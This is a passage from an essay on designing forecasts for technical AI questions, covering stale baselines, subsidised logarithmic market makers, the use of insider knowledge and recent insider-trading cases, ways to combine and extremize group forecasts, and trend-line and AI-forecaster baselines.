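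Hiding the crowd's forecast is only useful if people forecast while it is hidden. Metaculus can make that period count for half or even all of a question's "coverage", which measures how long someone had a forecast standing. By default, its spot scores use the forecasts in place when it reveals the crowd's forecast. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), run with Astral Codex Ten, ranked people only on the forecasts they had standing on 17 January. Later updates could not improve anyone's rank, so the contest did not reward copying the crowd afterwards, but it also did not reward keeping a forecast up to date.

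### Reference figures that go out of date

Most organizers put background figures in the question, such as the current best score on a benchmark. An accurate figure can help people who don't follow the subject, though perhaps only a little. In the German survey on school spending, telling members of the public an almost correct answer improved their predictions only slightly.

An out-of-date baseline can make forecasts worse, as the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 shows. The survey asked for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 and gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion. According to Epoch AI, that figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by that December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

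The stale figure explains only part of this error. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure in the survey, and applying that multiple to the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, which would have closed about 40% of the gap. Epoch AI's more cautious estimate is 22%. It triples the correct figure to get $19.2 billion, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple. Revenue rose almost fivefold, and most of the error came from underestimating that growth.

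The survey's coding question had a similar problem. It listed the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, as 55%. OpenAI's o3 model soon raised this to 71.7%, and the organizers updated the figure several weeks after the survey opened. Some respondents had already used the 55% figure in their reasoning. The median forecast was still too high, at 88% against an outcome of 80.9%.

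So a low baseline doesn't always produce a low forecast. It can partly cancel an error in the other direction, and then someone who sees only the final median would notice neither mistake. Updating the figure halfway through means that forecasters are in effect answering different questions, so the organizer needs to record which version each person saw.

Giving forecasters several dated values is better than giving them a single number. From three dated values, they can work out the growth rate and extend it to the present. If they have only "$4.7 billion", they have to guess the trend and can't tell that the figure is four months old.

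### Money for a thin market

In an ordinary prediction market, a trader can buy only if someone else is willing to sell. On a technical question with a dozen interested people, there may be no offers at all. Having few offers puts traders off, so even fewer come. Anyone who does post an offer also risks having it accepted only by someone who knows more.

A logarithmic market scoring rule, the design invented by Hanson, solves this with an automated market maker that always quotes a price. A sponsor covers its losses. Let *q*(yes) and *q*(no) be the numbers of contracts sold so far, each paying $1 if its answer is right, and let *b* be a number the sponsor chooses. The cost function is:

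C = *b* ln(e^(*q*(yes)/*b*) + e^(*q*(no)/*b*))

A trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The current price of a yes contract, which serves as the market's probability, is:

Price of yes = e^(*q*(yes)/*b*) / (e^(*q*(yes)/*b*) + e^(*q*(no)/*b*))

With *b* = 100 and nothing sold, the price is 50% and C = 100 × ln 2 = $69.31. A trader who buys 50 yes contracts raises C to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1) = $97.41, so they pay $28.10, or about 56 cents each. The price is now 62%. The next 50 contracts cost $33.92 and take the price to 73%. Each trade moves the price less when *b* is larger. With *b* = 250, the value the Good Judgment Project used, the same 100 contracts would have moved the price only to 60%.

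The cost function limits how much the sponsor can lose. If the answer is yes, the sponsor pays out *q*(yes) dollars and has collected the final value of C minus its starting value. Because the final value of C is always more than *q*(yes), the loss is always less than the starting value, which here is $69.31. The loss gets close to that amount only if traders push the price almost to 100%.

To start the market at 10%, the sponsor sets *q*(no) to 100 × ln 9 = 219.72 before anyone trades. C then starts at 100 × ln 10 = $230.26, which is the most the sponsor can lose if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, the sponsor doesn't have to pay out on the 219.72 contracts that nobody bought, so it can lose at most $230.26 − $219.72 = $10.54.

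| Starting price | Greatest loss if yes | Greatest loss if no |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $69 | $69 |
| 10% | $230 | $11 |
| 1% | $461 | $1 |

The starting price is therefore an initial forecast that the sponsor backs with money. If the true chance is 10%, starting there limits the average loss to about $33, compared with $69 for starting at 50%. If the true chance is 40%, starting at 10% raises that limit to $98. A sponsor with no good estimate should start at 50%.

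The sponsor's loss pays traders for information. A trader who moves the price from one probability to another earns *b* times the change in the log score, so the market pays people for improving on the previous forecast and charges them for making it worse. If an expert believes the chance is 30% when the price is 10%, then with *b* = 100 they would buy 135 contracts for about $25 and expect to make about $15. That is poor pay for reading a long technical report, particularly if the question resolves in two years. With *b* = 1,000, the expected profit is about $154, and the sponsor's greatest loss from a 10% start rises to about $2,300. A sensible way to choose *b* is to decide what an expert's time is worth and work backwards.

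If *b* is very large, prices move too little when traders have limited funds. In the Good Judgment Project's elite market, Atanasov and colleagues could improve the average Brier score from 0.173 to 0.161 by moving prices further from 50%. They mention a smaller *b* as another remedy.

The same researchers randomly assigned traders to this design or to an ordinary market. Brier scores were 14% lower with the automated market maker, and the gains were clearest on questions with few traders. The traders used play money, so the test is better evidence for having a market maker than for any particular dollar amount.

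### A procedure for seeding a question

The procedure below adapts the Delphi method, in which people answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The estimation experiments support exchanging numbers. The Good Judgment Project's teams, whose members shared information but submitted their own forecasts, provide some evidence for exchanging reasons too.

1. **Write the question with dated figures.** Give at least three past values and their sources. Save every version, and record which one each forecaster saw.
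2. **Collect independent first forecasts.** Ask at least ten people, including the core of strong forecasters, for a probability and a short written reason. Show nobody else's number until they have all answered.
3. **Share the evidence.** Publish the reasons without names and give them equal space. Show the whole range of forecasts, since an average hides disagreement and a few extreme answers can distort it. Correct any figure that has changed.
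4. **Collect revised forecasts privately.** Keep both rounds. If the range has narrowed a lot but nobody produced new evidence, use the first round's range to judge how uncertain the group is.
5. **Open the question to everyone else.** In a poll, hide the revised median for the first two weeks and score the forecasts made in that time. In a market, use the revised median as the starting price, and set *b* high enough to pay for an expert's time.
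6. **Repeat steps 2 to 4 when a reference figure changes substantially.** A new model that raises the best score by 17 points, as o3 did, is a good reason to start again.

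## Using insiders' knowledge despite their interests

Reference figures and subsidies help forecasters use public information well. But on many technical AI questions, people inside a company already know part of the answer. They have often promised not to share it, and some gain if outsiders believe a particular answer.

### What insiders know, and for how long

Most insiders work for AI developers, but outside evaluators such as METR and officials at government bodies that test models, such as the UK AI Security Institute, know some of the same things.

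| Information | Who may have it besides the developer's staff | When the public finds out |
|---|---|---|
| How good an unreleased model is | Evaluators and officials with early access | Usually at release, often months later |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Evaluators, for the tests they run | When the developer publishes them, if it does |
| Release plans | Business partners | On the day, or through a leak |
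| Security incidents | Other affected companies, some officials | When someone reports them, if anyone does |

Insiders' early access helps most on short-term questions. Suppose the length of task that models can handle doubles every seven months, and an employee is already using a model that the public will get in six. That model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best public model can (2^(6/7)). Knowing this could settle a question about the end of this year. On a question about 2032, it adds one more point to a trend that outsiders can already see, and the employee still has to guess at the following years.

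Outsiders are at the greatest disadvantage on questions about work inside an AI company. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, has complained that public evidence is inadequate. A forecaster estimating how much AI speeds up a developer's research would want to know which tasks staff give to models, how often staff have to redo the work, and how much computing power the experiments use, but only the developer has full records of these.

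### Intelligence analysts against the Good Judgment Project

The main test of forecasting with secret information comes from American intelligence. In 2010, the Director of National Intelligence's office and IARPA, the agency that ran the Good Judgment Project's tournament, opened a prediction market on the government's classified network. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that the market drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. They traded for points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest.

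Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues compared this market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23, and the project's best method scored 0.15, which is 34.7% lower. For several reasons, the study doesn't show that superforecasters beat analysts with secret information by 30%, though people have since cited it as proof of that.

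The winning method used the latest forecasts from a selection of the people in the project's polls, which included thousands of ordinary forecasters, not just the few dozen superforecasters. A formula gave more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and high scores on psychological tests, then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The researchers picked this method after seeing how about twenty had performed, though several others came within 2% of it.

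The analysts' only combined forecast was a market price. Nobody knows how they would have scored if someone had polled them and applied the same formula. The 10% gap that IFP found, which could have been chance, came from comparing the analysts' market with one the project ran. Leech and Yagudin say that the plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the intelligence analysts. Most of the 34.7% therefore seems to come from a good formula for combining forecasts.

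The people in the classified market may not have been experts on the questions they answered. One commenter on that review, who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting, gave the example of a specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa predicting the price of the rouble. Some analysts may have treated the market as a game or a break from work.

Good Judgment now accepts much of this. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work there, write that they have no data on whether any superforecaster was more accurate than any analyst. Their closest substitute is a result from the following season, when a market of superforecasters did about as well as the winning formula. This evidence combines two comparisons from different years with different questions, and a difference too small to be significant could still be real. They also point out that the 30% figure appeared in a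 *Washington Post* column on 1 November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed. They don't know what the columnist had seen.

People without security clearance did about as well as people with it when both groups traded in markets, so secret information gave no measurable advantage on average. Secrets could still have been decisive on a few of the 139 questions, as they were before the invasion of Ukraine. They may also be more useful in AI, because a developer's own test results come much closer to answering a threshold question than an intercepted phone call does to settling the fate of a government.

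### Why secret information may help less than people expect

People give information extra weight because it is secret. Travers and colleagues ran three experiments on foreign policy (*The Secrecy Heuristic*, 2014). In the first, participants relied more on secret than on public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, they rated information in documents supposedly from the State Department and the National Security Council more highly when the documents were secret. The experiments didn't score any forecasts, so this bias is only a possible explanation for the analysts' results. It is also a plausible risk at AI companies, where an employee who has seen an impressive internal demonstration may become too confident, and a board that hears about it from the employee may become even more confident.

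Classified markets also see little trading. The American one received about 44 forecasts per person over its ten years. The commenter's white paper argued that limits on participation leave such markets with too few traders, so they need automated market makers. An AI company with 30 people cleared to discuss a dangerous-capability test would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

Few people used the market's results. Samotin and colleagues say it was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, yet one of their interviewees estimated that analysts had cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports. Its funding ran out in 2020 after no office would take it over permanently. The accuracy claim also has a weakness, because intelligence reports mostly express likelihood in words rather than numbers. Researchers had to ask readers to estimate the probabilities, and the readers' average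 Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362.

The researchers interviewed 25 national security professionals about why the market had so little effect. Sixty per cent cited bureaucratic politics, such as specialists protecting their status, 56% said decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities, and 48% said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% blamed difficulty of use or lack of transparency. Most interviewees had links to forecasting projects, so they may have been too ready to blame their colleagues.

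### Prediction markets inside companies

Companies have run similar markets on their own plans. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials producer. Cowgill had helped create Google's market while working there.

| | Google | Ford | Third firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Who could trade | All staff | Staff in relevant departments | 58 invited staff |
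| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Main subjects | Company goals | Weekly car sales, new features | Economy, prices, politics |
| Squared error compared with in-house experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8% to 9% lower |

The Ford result is the most impressive because the company takes its sales forecasts seriously and employs experts to make them, but it rests on only 78 forecasts and could be due to chance. At Google, the "expert" was usually a product manager whom the organizers had asked to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, and who may not have put much effort into it.

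Google's staff were too optimistic, overpricing outcomes that were good for the company by about 10 percentage points. The bias was largest, at about 24 points, on whether teams would finish projects on time, which staff had the most control over. It was smaller, and could have been chance, on how many people would use a product or how good it would be. On outside events, staff leaned about 11 points toward outcomes that were bad for the company.

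These estimates, together with a tendency for prices to move too far, imply that when the market gave a project a 70% chance of finishing on time, the real chance was about 40%, and when it gave 90%, the real chance was about 55%. The figures come from only 38 markets on deadlines, so another company shouldn't copy them, but an AI developer could work out its own correction in the same way.

In Google's data, members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades. They were more optimistic than other traders, and their extra knowledge did not earn them a profit. Programmers, along with staff at headquarters and in the New York office, tended to trade against this optimism and did better. People who knew the company well but had no part in the project were the best source. New hires were especially optimistic, perhaps because they took deadlines to be forecasts when managers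 meant them as goals.

Some of the optimism came from traders' mood. When Google's share price rose by 2%, prices for good outcomes were 3 to 4 points higher for a day or so. The bias had almost disappeared by the end of the period, as traders gained experience and the less successful ones dropped out.

Ford's market on new features did badly. Staff predicted whether features such as an in-car vacuum cleaner would interest enough people in a focus group, and on average overpriced them by about 11 points. Features with only mixed support among employees seem never to have drawn enough interest. The data covered only about two weeks, which gave traders little chance to learn. The third firm's market showed almost no bias, probably because it covered outside events and ran for nearly five years with a committed group, who averaged 220 trades each.

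Managers didn't always welcome accurate forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or limited a market after it had forecast problems with a project, and one of those projects became a well-known debacle. Managers at Google responded better to unwelcome forecasts. For six quarters, the company had failed to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and traders had kept predicting the failure. An executive told staff he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", changed the plan and filled the post in the next quarter.

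Google avoided markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue, and on projects too secret for all staff to discuss. The same rule at an AI developer would exclude most questions about unreleased models and dangerous abilities. Companies continue to try internal markets, however. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021), a report for the lending company Upstart, mentions that Google had started another one.

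### What insiders stand to gain

Staff at AI developers often own shares, which gives them a reason to talk up revenue and products. The effect on their safety forecasts is harder to predict. Reaching a dangerous-capability threshold suggests that a product is powerful, but the company may have reason to delay announcing it. An employee might therefore overstate the chance that a model will reach the threshold and understate the chance that the company will announce it.

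Company leaders' public forecasts help to attract investors and recruits, and have tended to predict developments earlier than they happened. Because of confidentiality agreements, the people who speak in public are mostly those the company allows to speak. Former staff may be franker, but their information starts going out of date when they leave.

Insiders' interests are hardest to deal with when insiders control the outcome. OpenAI set itself the goal of building an "automated research intern", and announced in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that it had met the goal. The company also held the evidence and judged the result. An employee who had forecast success would have earned an excellent score, but might have known only that the company's leaders were keen to announce it. Outsiders would learn little about AI from such a forecast.

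An organizer can reduce this problem by asking questions that someone outside the company resolves. For the intern, the question might be whether an outside evaluator will find that OpenAI's agents complete at least half of a fixed set of research tasks without help. OpenAI would still influence the result, since it builds the agents, but it would no longer judge whether they succeeded. When only the company can resolve a question, it is better to treat its leaders' forecasts as statements of intent.

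### Staff who bet on their employers

AI company staff have already used prediction markets to profit from what they know. OpenAI fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to a WIRED report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company has not named the person or described the trades. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes suspicious bets totaling more than $309,000 from 13 new Polymarket accounts shortly before OpenAI launched its web browser. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* gives a wider count of 77 suspicious bets from 60 accounts. The accounts are anonymous, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI's staff placed the bets.

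The largest known case concerns Google, although the bets weren't about AI. In May 2026, American prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer, with using confidential search data to bet on which people would top Google's annual "Year in Search" list. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he risked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026) adds that he allegedly backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar first, then switched to the singer d4vd when the internal data changed. No court had ruled on the allegations when Sidley was writing. The case was the first of its kind against an employee of a public company, and followed charges in April against a US soldier accused of trading on classified military information, according to Debevoise's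 *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026).

Prediction markets have tightened their rules on insider trading. On 23 March 2026, Polymarket banned trades by people who can influence the outcome and trades that breach a duty of confidence, even if the trader got the information second-hand, according to the law firm Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026). Kalshi announced new measures the same day. Fortune (2026) links the timing to a bill from two senators that could have severely restricted the industry.

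Kalshi also bans anyone who works for a contract's "source agency", the organization whose information decides the result, according to Seward & Kissel's *When Content Becomes Confidential* (2026). On a contract about whether OpenAI will declare a model Critical, that would presumably exclude everyone at OpenAI. Since June 2026, Kalshi has also made traders in sensitive markets disclose their employers, according to The Block's *Kalshi requires traders to disclose employers to curb insider trading* (2026). The company blocked more than 100 potential insider trades in the first quarter of 2026 and referred 20 cases to law enforcement, crypto.news reports. Much insider trading will still go undetected. One lawyer told S&P Global (2026) that platforms can't identify insiders unless their trading is obviously suspicious, for example because they have a perfect record.

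Employers are starting to restrict insiders' bets on prediction markets. OpenAI now names these markets in its ban on using inside information for personal gain. Rules on trading a company's shares don't cover such bets. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* gives the example of Anthropic, whose plan for managing employees' share sales would not apply to someone betting on the date of a model release.

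Regulators are relying mostly on existing law. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives, claims "full authority to police" insider trading on prediction markets (Front Office Sports, 2026). Congress had not passed any of the bills on the subject by June 2026 (The Block, *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*).

Sidley points to two weaknesses in the Google prosecution. After a 2025 appeal ruling, wire fraud covers confidential business information only if it has independent economic value to the company. Commodities fraud doesn't have that requirement, but it depends on the contract counting as a "swap", and a list of popular searches may not have wide enough financial effects to qualify. The date of a major model release would probably meet both requirements. The result of an unpublished safety test is less certain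 to, because a company might find it hard to show that it has commercial value.

### Whether insider trading makes prices more accurate

Supporters of insider trading argue that a market exists to produce accurate prices and that insiders know the answer. According to Gizmodo, Polymarket and Kalshi had both courted people with inside information on the grounds that their bets are a useful signal. If an employee knows a model has failed a safety test, their trades move the price toward the truth, and the public learns something the company would have hidden.

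Someone who knows the answer and has enough money can correct a wrong price, but often too late for the correction to be useful. The suspicious bets on OpenAI's browser came shortly before the launch, when the insiders' risk was lowest and the information was about to become public. A regulator deciding whether to prepare for a dangerous model needs the forecast months earlier.

Insiders also need large markets to make the risk worthwhile. In an automated market like Hanson's with *b* = 100, a trader who knows that the answer is yes and pushes the price from 10% to 99% earns 100 × ln(9.9), or about $229. That is too little to justify risking a job at an AI company, and with *b* = 1,000 the profit is still only about $2,300. Small subsidized markets on technical safety questions will therefore attract few insiders, whatever their rules on insider trading.

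Another objection is that the price reveals the secret to everyone. Landymore's *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (2026) criticizes insiders' bets for broadcasting military plans to the world. A market on whether thieves have copied a model's weights could likewise reveal to the thieves whether the company had noticed them.

Other traders may also leave once they expect to lose to insiders, and the price would then reflect less public knowledge. An insider with money at stake has a reason to withhold evidence until they have finished buying, or to influence the result. For example, they could bet that a release will be delayed and then raise a series of minor objections to delay it.

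Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, has a different defence, that open trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*, 2026). The Google case partly supports him. Online observers began to suspect that the account "AlphaRaccoon" belonged to a Google insider, and Spagnuolo allegedly then removed the username. But they noticed only because the account kept winning, and by then the price already reflected his inside information.

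For AI safety questions, the case against paying insiders through public markets is stronger. An organizer can reward them with scores and credit instead and choose who sees their forecasts.

### Four ways to collect insiders' forecasts

| Method | Who sees the forecasts before resolution | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed and scored | Nobody, or a named board | Builds a record without leaking | May have no effect on decisions |
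| Pooled across companies | Everyone, as one combined figure | Dilutes each company's interests | Rivals can work backwards from the figure |
| Internal market | Staff and managers | Updates continuously | Thin, and managers can close it |
| Independent evaluator | The evaluator | The forecaster has less to gain | Depends on what the company shows them |

In a sealed forecast, staff send their probabilities and reasons to a custodian outside the company, who keeps them secret until the question resolves and then opens and scores them. When the forecasts come in, the custodian publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone changed it. Staff should give two probabilities, one based only on public information and one based on everything they know. If someone says 30% and 60%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.16 (lower is better).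 Over several dozen questions, the difference between the two averages would show whether inside information was helping.

If forecasts are sealed from everyone, they can't be used until it is too late to act. It is better to give a named group, such as a safety board or regulator, access from the start. The organizer should choose this group first, because in the American classified market no office was obliged to read the forecasts. Confidential judgments can still be scored. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, by Friedman and Zeckhauser, argues that objections to scoring intelligence estimates are generally unfounded. The British government already has a platform where civil servants, diplomats and intelligence staff forecast anonymously and track their accuracy, as Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes.

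Pooling forecasts from several companies suits questions about the whole industry, such as whether any developer will report a certain ability within a year. Staff at each company forecast separately, and a neutral body publishes only the combined figure. With few companies, a participant can still learn about its rivals' forecasts from that figure. If there are two and the published average is 50%, a company that submitted 80% knows that its rival submitted 20%. With three, it knows only that the other two averaged 35%. To reveal less, the neutral body could publish rounded figures, wait until at least five companies have answered, or include outside forecasters. Lawyers should also check the arrangement, because competitors who exchange their plans can break competition law.

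If the companies are all too optimistic about AI progress, pooling their forecasts won't fix that. The neutral body should therefore keep a separate record of each company's forecasts, so that it can later measure their errors and correct for them.

Internal markets are best for frequent questions with quick answers, such as whether a training run will finish on schedule. An AI developer could copy the third firm's model, which relied on a few dozen committed people and years of practice. It should give extra weight to knowledgeable staff outside the project team, since such staff corrected the optimism at Google. If only ten people are eligible to answer a question, a poll is simpler and doesn't require trading partners.

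An independent evaluator can inspect the model and test results under a confidentiality agreement, then make its own forecast. It has no direct stake in the outcome, but it may depend on the company for access and future work, which is a good reason to score its forecasts too. It can also collect sealed forecasts from staff and compare them with what it has seen. Sometimes it helps most by persuading the company to publish a test result, so that outside forecasters no longer need an insider's probability.

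Whichever method organizers choose, they should record each forecaster's employer, shareholdings and role in the decision. They should ask first for facts, such as the latest test score and the planned release date, and then for a probability, because people tend to skew a probability more easily than a number that someone can check.

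## Combining the groups and checking them against trend lines and AI forecasters

Once all three groups have made their forecasts, someone has to combine them into one probability. Suppose the question is whether a developer will report a certain dangerous ability within a year. The crowd says 10%, the generalists say 20% and the insiders say 60%. Each figure should be the median of that group's forecasts, so that a thousand people in the crowd don't outweigh ten insiders.

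The median of the three forecasts is 20%, and the mean is 30%. The third common method is the geometric mean of odds, where the odds for a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). The three forecasts have odds of 0.111, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is 0.0417, and its cube root is 0.347, which converts back to a probability of 0.347/1.347, or about 26%.

The methods' results differ more when one group is very confident. In the table, the crowd stays at 10% and the generalists at 20%, and only the insiders' forecast changes.

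| Insiders | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 30% | 26% |
| 99% | 20% | 43% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 3% |

The median can be the same whether the insiders say 60% or 99%, so it discards some of the information in their forecast. The mean hardly distinguishes 0.1% from 1%, although those forecasts differ by a factor of ten. The geometric mean of odds reflects both differences, but one careless 0.1% can drag it down. A sensible default is therefore to take the median within each group, where careless answers are likely, and the geometric mean of odds across groups.

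The mean is the right way to combine forecasts when they rest on different assumptions and only one of those assumptions can be true. If the chance is 50% under one reading of the question and 10% under another, and the resolver is equally likely to choose either, the combined forecast should be 30%.

With ordinary forecasts, the choice of formula matters less than people who argue about it suggest. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) compared methods on 123 events that 44 superforecasters had predicted. The mean had a Brier score of 0.132 and the geometric mean of odds 0.128. Giving every event a probability equal to the share of the 123 that happened would have scored 0.152.

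### When to push the result towards 0 or 1

A combined forecast is often too close to 50%, and *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* identifies two causes. First, random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean towards the middle, because someone who should say 97% can err downwards by a long way but upwards by only three points. The median and, arguably, the geometric mean of odds avoid this problem. Second, each person has seen only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly, which affects all three methods.

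The right correction for hedging depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. The forecasts alone don't show this, because three people could each forecast 70% whether they all read the same blog post or each found different evidence.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar give a formula for the size of the push when all forecasters have the same amount of information. Let *z* be a probability's position on the standard normal curve (0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70%). Let *N* be the number of forecasters, *d* the fraction of the relevant evidence each one has, and *v* the share of it any two have in common.

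Combined *z* = *m* × average *z*

*m* = *g*√(1 − *d*) / √(1 − *dg*), where *g* = *N* / ((*N* − 1)*v* + 1)

The table applies this to three forecasters who each say 70% and each have a tenth of the evidence.

| Evidence that any two share | Multiplier *m* | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.40 | 96% |
| Half | 1.54 | 79% |
| 90% | 1.08 | 71% |
| All | 1.00 | 70% |

When forecasters share half their evidence, their average needs about two-thirds less extremizing (pushing toward 0% or 100%) than if they shared none. Satopää and colleagues note that the average of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, because its members know a lot and discuss it. People who forecast AI progress mostly read the same company reports, METR charts and few blogs, so extremizing their average by a standard amount will usually be too much.

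Extremizing can also push a forecast in the wrong direction. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues for pushing a forecast away from the base rate rather than away from 50%. On several public data sets, its method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, and did so much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it.

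Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tentatively recommends multiplying the average log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by a factor that is about 1.4 for three forecasts and approaches 1.7 for a large group. This pushes the forecast away from 50%, which lowers the 26% in the running example to 18%. If similar events have happened 15% of the time, pushing away from that base rate instead raises it to 31%. The three forecasts also fall on both sides of 15%, which is the warning sign for not pushing at all, so I would leave this one at 26%.

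If the insiders gave two probabilities, as recommended for sealed forecasts, we can make better use of their private evidence. Suppose they said 30% from public information and 60% from everything they know. Their odds rose from 0.43 to 1.5, a factor of 3.5, which measures how strong they think the private evidence is. The combined forecast of the crowd and the generalists is 14%, or odds of 1 to 6. Multiplying those odds by 3.5 gives 37%. This assumes the insiders judged their own evidence correctly, so until they have a scored record it would be prudent to multiply by the square root of the factor instead, which gives 24%.

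### Weighting by record

The geometric mean can give more weight to a group with a better record by using a weighted average of the groups' log-odds. In the example, doubling the crowd's weight gives a combined forecast of 21%, doubling the generalists' gives 24% and doubling the insiders' gives 33%.

Forecasting skill carries over only partly from one subject to another, so each group's track record should come from the same kind of event as the questions being forecast, with a similar time to resolution. The records should also show how much each group's errors overlap with the others'. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of AI forecasting systems, concludes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one.

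Adding a less accurate forecaster can improve an average more than adding a better one, if the less accurate forecaster's errors are less correlated with the others'. Suppose the best forecaster has an error variance of 0.05. Averaging their forecasts with those of an equally good colleague reduces the variance only to 0.048 if the correlation between their errors is 0.9. Averaging them with the forecasts of someone worse, whose error variance is 0.07, reduces it to 0.033 if the correlation is 0.1.

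Weights learned from past questions can still do poorly on new ones. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system, describes fitting weights to blend the system's forecasts with the market price. On one question set, the system got about a third of the weight, and the blend beat both the system and the market. On another, the system got most of the weight, and the blend did worse than the system alone on questions left out of the fitting. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), on a contest in judging new ventures, reports that combinations rarely beat the best individual and often got worse when they included weak forecasters. But nobody knew in advance who the best individual would be, which is the usual reason for combining forecasts.

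If the groups have fewer than about 50 questions in common, I would start with equal weights and never give one group more than twice the weight of another. That limit is my judgement, but the next calculation shows why it should be tight.

### How many questions it takes to tell two panels apart

When two panels answer the same *n* questions, we can subtract one panel's Brier score from the other's on each question. The average difference estimates the true average gap, *d*, with a standard error of *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. The average is significant at the usual 5% level when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

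*n* = (1.96 × *s* / *d*)²

With *s* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.03, *n* is about 270. Both inputs, which the table also uses, are invented, and an organizer should replace *s* with the figure from their own data. This estimate of *n* is low because the measured gap will fall short of the true one about half the time.

| Questions | Chance the better panel has the better average | Chance the gap is significant |
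|---|---|---|
| 25 | 73% | 9% |
| 50 | 80% | 14% |
| 100 | 88% | 22% |
| 270 | 98% | 50% |
| 545 | Over 99% | 80% |

Most AI tournaments have well under 100 resolved questions. On these figures, a tournament with 50 would miss a real and useful gap between panels about six times in seven, so its finding of "no significant difference" would be almost no evidence that the panels are equal. The panel leading after 50 questions is still more likely than not to be the better one, which is enough reason to give it slightly more weight but not to dismiss the other.

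Correlated questions make this worse. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of questions provides only as much information as ten independent ones. Questions on new subjects therefore help more than extra benchmark questions.

Metaculus has run into the same limit with much better data. In its FutureEval contests, AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions before the outcomes are known. For the spring 2026 contest, Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports that the bot team trailed by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. A gap of 1.25 would be significant only if the interval were about a third as wide, which would take around 830 questions.

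### The first baseline: continue the trend

Every forecast of a technical AI question should come with two cheap baselines, a trend line and an AI forecast. A panel that can't beat them isn't worth paying for, and a panel that disagrees with them should be able to explain why. Showing that a panel is better takes many questions, so the burden of proof should fall on the panel, which costs more.

The first baseline is trend extrapolation, which the individual participants failed to beat in the 2022 tournament. It should produce a probability so that we can score it like any other forecast. Suppose a measure of ability stands at 3 hours and has been doubling every seven months, and the question is whether it will reach 12 hours within a year. That takes two doublings, and the trend gives 12/7 = 1.71 doublings in a year. To turn this into a probability, the forecaster extends the trend by one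 year from each of several past dates and records how far each extension missed. If the misses have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the target is 0.57 standard deviations above the trend, and the baseline forecast is 28%.

Someone should write down the rule for the trend line, including which data points count, before the panel meets. Otherwise it is easy to choose a starting date that gives the answer people already believe. For announcements, the typical gap between earlier ones serves as the trend.

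### The second baseline: AI forecasters

An AI forecaster searches for news, reasons about the question and returns a probability within minutes. Two public comparisons provide most of the evidence that the best ones roughly match skilled people on ordinary questions.

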